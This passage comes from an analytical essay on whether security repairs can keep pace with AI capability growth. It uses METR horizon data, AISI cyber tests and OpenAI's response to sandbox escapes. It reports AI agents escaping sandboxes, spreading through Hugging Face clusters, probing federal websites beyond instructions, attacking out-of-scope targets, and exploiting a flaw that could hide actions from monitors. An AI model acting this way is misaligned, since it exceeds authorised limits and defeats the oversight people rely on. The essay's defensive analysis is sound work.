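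METR added much longer tasks in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that rate, the 16-month race would take about 14 months. In January, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. A work week is roughly 40 hours, so progress was near the fast end of her forecast, although the tasks have changed since then.

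In the same update, METR found models weaker at work that requires judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring about escapes, because it is usually clear at once whether a system has got through a barrier. It is harder to tell whether anyone has noticed, so systems may improve more slowly at staying hidden.

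Growth may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a November METR report that examined Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and thought AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including the analysis of what might slow this down.

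An organization that doubled its safeguards every four months would stay ahead indefinitely if the AI's ability also doubled every four months, but if ability doubled every two months, the AI would catch up in 16 months. METR's recent horizon figures may already include some of this acceleration, so halving the 3.6-month doubling time as well would be a mistake. Defenders can also use the same AI systems to work faster.

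### Task length as a stand-in for safeguards

Task length is only a proxy for the strength of safeguards. A system that can do a week's programming can't necessarily beat a safeguard that would take a human attacker a week. A security team may change the safeguard during the attack, whereas the programming task stays the same. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't halve the protection that comes from having no outside connection.

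Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree on a thermometer always means the same rise in temperature. Without such a scale, people can't say that AI has improved by a certain amount. The race assumes that ability and safeguards share such a scale, so it can show how the answer depends on the rates, but it can't give a date.

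Data from real work also give a much lower starting point than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's research tasks that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit to these four figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months.

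The growth rate is only slightly lower than METR's, but a horizon of about two hours is more than four doublings short of a work week. That shortfall is as large as the gap between the best and worst safeguards in the race. People who agree on the growth rate could therefore disagree by well over a year about when a system will reach a given level.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do. He points out that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. This is a strong objection to using the chart to predict when AI will do most office work. It matters less for escapes that allow many attempts, but still matters for escapes that must go unnoticed.

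Tests of actual attacks are more relevant to the race between AI progress and security repair. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI released the two models less than three months apart, so the cost of the same attack fell by more than half in that time, at least as fast as METR's horizons would suggest. These results cover only one network and two models from one company, and part of the drop could be due to pricing.

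Zero Energy also shows how AI progress can overtake a slow defense. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to prepare and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If ability doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4 times in five months, so a defense that takes that long to build would face much stronger models on its first day than the ones it was designed to stop. AISI said there was no evidence yet that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow.

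### How long before anyone can run an equally able model

Even if a closed model's weights never leak, people can download open-weight models of similar ability some months later. Epoch AI has estimated this lag at about four months for general capability. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

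If the cyber lag stays the same, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, should appear between January and April 2027. But AISI compared release dates, and developers have their strongest models for some time before releasing them. The July break-in came from a model that OpenAI never released. An equally capable open model could therefore appear more than seven months after a closed model first escapes inside a lab.

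In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Other organizations therefore have a deadline for fixing their security, even if OpenAI contains its own systems perfectly from now on. A lag of four to seven months allows for between one and two doublings at the four-month rate. An organization that could already withstand attacks two to about three and a half times as strong as the current best would have nothing to fix in that time, but most don't know whether they could.

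### What OpenAI repaired

After its repair in early July failed, OpenAI made changes well beyond the package store. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

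OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and two separate layers of network isolation for riskier work. It has removed or restricted shared services that could offer a way around these barriers. If a monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

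Meeting those targets would be a large improvement. On July 19, OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests. The agents took about half a day to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so a response within an hour could have stopped them early. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. That is expensive for a company racing its competitors, but small compared with a doubling of ability every few months.

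On September 20, a research model escaped again, using a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it contained the incident. The escape depended on this lapse, so it is weak evidence of the model's ability, but it came two months after the company began rebuilding its defenses.

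OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing, on September 25, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI later said it paused because of the September 20 escape and put the pause at 11 days, which means the pause began on the day of the escape.

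OpenAI resumed training on October 1. It had said it would do so only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents used unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents found. The company also said that agents had no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

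OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new approach as building offline environments, which outside experts had recommended in July. Removing a connection can help more than strengthening it, because a more capable system then has less to attack. But the agents' success during the tests shows that isolating a research cluster is harder than it sounds.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

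The two training pauses together lasted about 25 days, or a fifth of a four-month doubling time, and covered only some of the work at one company, OpenAI. They mattered mainly because OpenAI used them to find and fix flaws. They didn't slow its releases for long, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November. Mowshowitz calls that model "pretty misaligned" in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

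### Repairs elsewhere

Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, said in a post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". But Anthropic's models had already broken into real companies by then, so the company wasn't learning only from somebody else's escape.

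Little is public about what developers with no incident of their own have done in response. They may have quietly rebuilt their sandboxes or done nothing. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on premise 5, because that premise concerns the organizations from which no AI has escaped yet. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but those notices don't show whether the recipients have fixed anything.

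Software suppliers can fix a flaw for all their users at once, but they are sometimes slow to do it. During its autumn tests, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. The project's developers had corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only months later, after OpenAI reported the flaw. Until then, even organizations that installed every official update would have remained exposed.

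The NCSC advises organizations to find and address vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take systems offline if they can't be properly updated or monitored, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. So the defenses exist, but many organizations haven't adopted them.

### Whether the first escape gives enough warning

The first escape might warn everyone else in time, and the events after July give this hope some support. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and Irregular then told its other customers about the open connection. OpenAI also used its own models to find flaws before other agents did. If a barrier has a limited number of flaws, defenders who keep searching will eventually have few left to fix, and those will be hard to find.

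The pessimistic view is that repairs close known routes while more capable systems find new ones. OpenAI's experience so far fits this view better. Agents got past its July repair in less than two days, a model escaped again in September, and OpenAI's own agents then found more ways out of the rebuilt environments. However, OpenAI ran that last test to find such escapes, so they are also evidence that its repair process works.

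Attempts to make models better behaved raise the same problem. *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulation, so OpenAI may have largely fixed the behavior it knew about without fixing the general tendency behind it.

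The pessimistic view is probably right about any single sandbox made of complicated software, because such software has many flaws and nobody knows how many remain. But an organization doesn't need a perfect sandbox if it can catch an escape within an hour and stop the system. The hopeful view is therefore stronger for organizations that have cut outside connections and tested their detection than for those that rely on fixing flaws one at a time.

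Better data could settle much of this, such as records of how long each repair lasts before an agent gets past it, taken over several generations of models in the same environment. If that time grew from days to months as the models improved, defenders would be gaining. If it stayed at days, premise 5 would look much stronger, at least for that kind of barrier. Counting fixed flaws wouldn't help, because the count would rise in both cases.

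Defenders could also estimate how many flaws are left by having two teams of agents search the same environment separately. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws and 10 of them are the same. Each team found half of the other's flaws, which suggests that each finds about half of all flaws. There are then probably about 40 in total, and 10 are still unknown. If only one flaw appears on both lists, the estimate is 400, and fixing the 39 known ones would barely help. Both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, so the true number is probably higher. A stronger model might also find kinds of flaw that neither team could.

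The systems tested in Zero Energy lacked any security fixes from September 2026 onwards. AISI could rerun the test with current updates and a live security team. If the same models then failed and the next generation succeeded a few months later, that would be a first direct measurement of how much delay a repair provides. Outside inspectors would have to check how many of the developers that have reported no escape made the repairs OpenAI recommended, and how long those repairs took.
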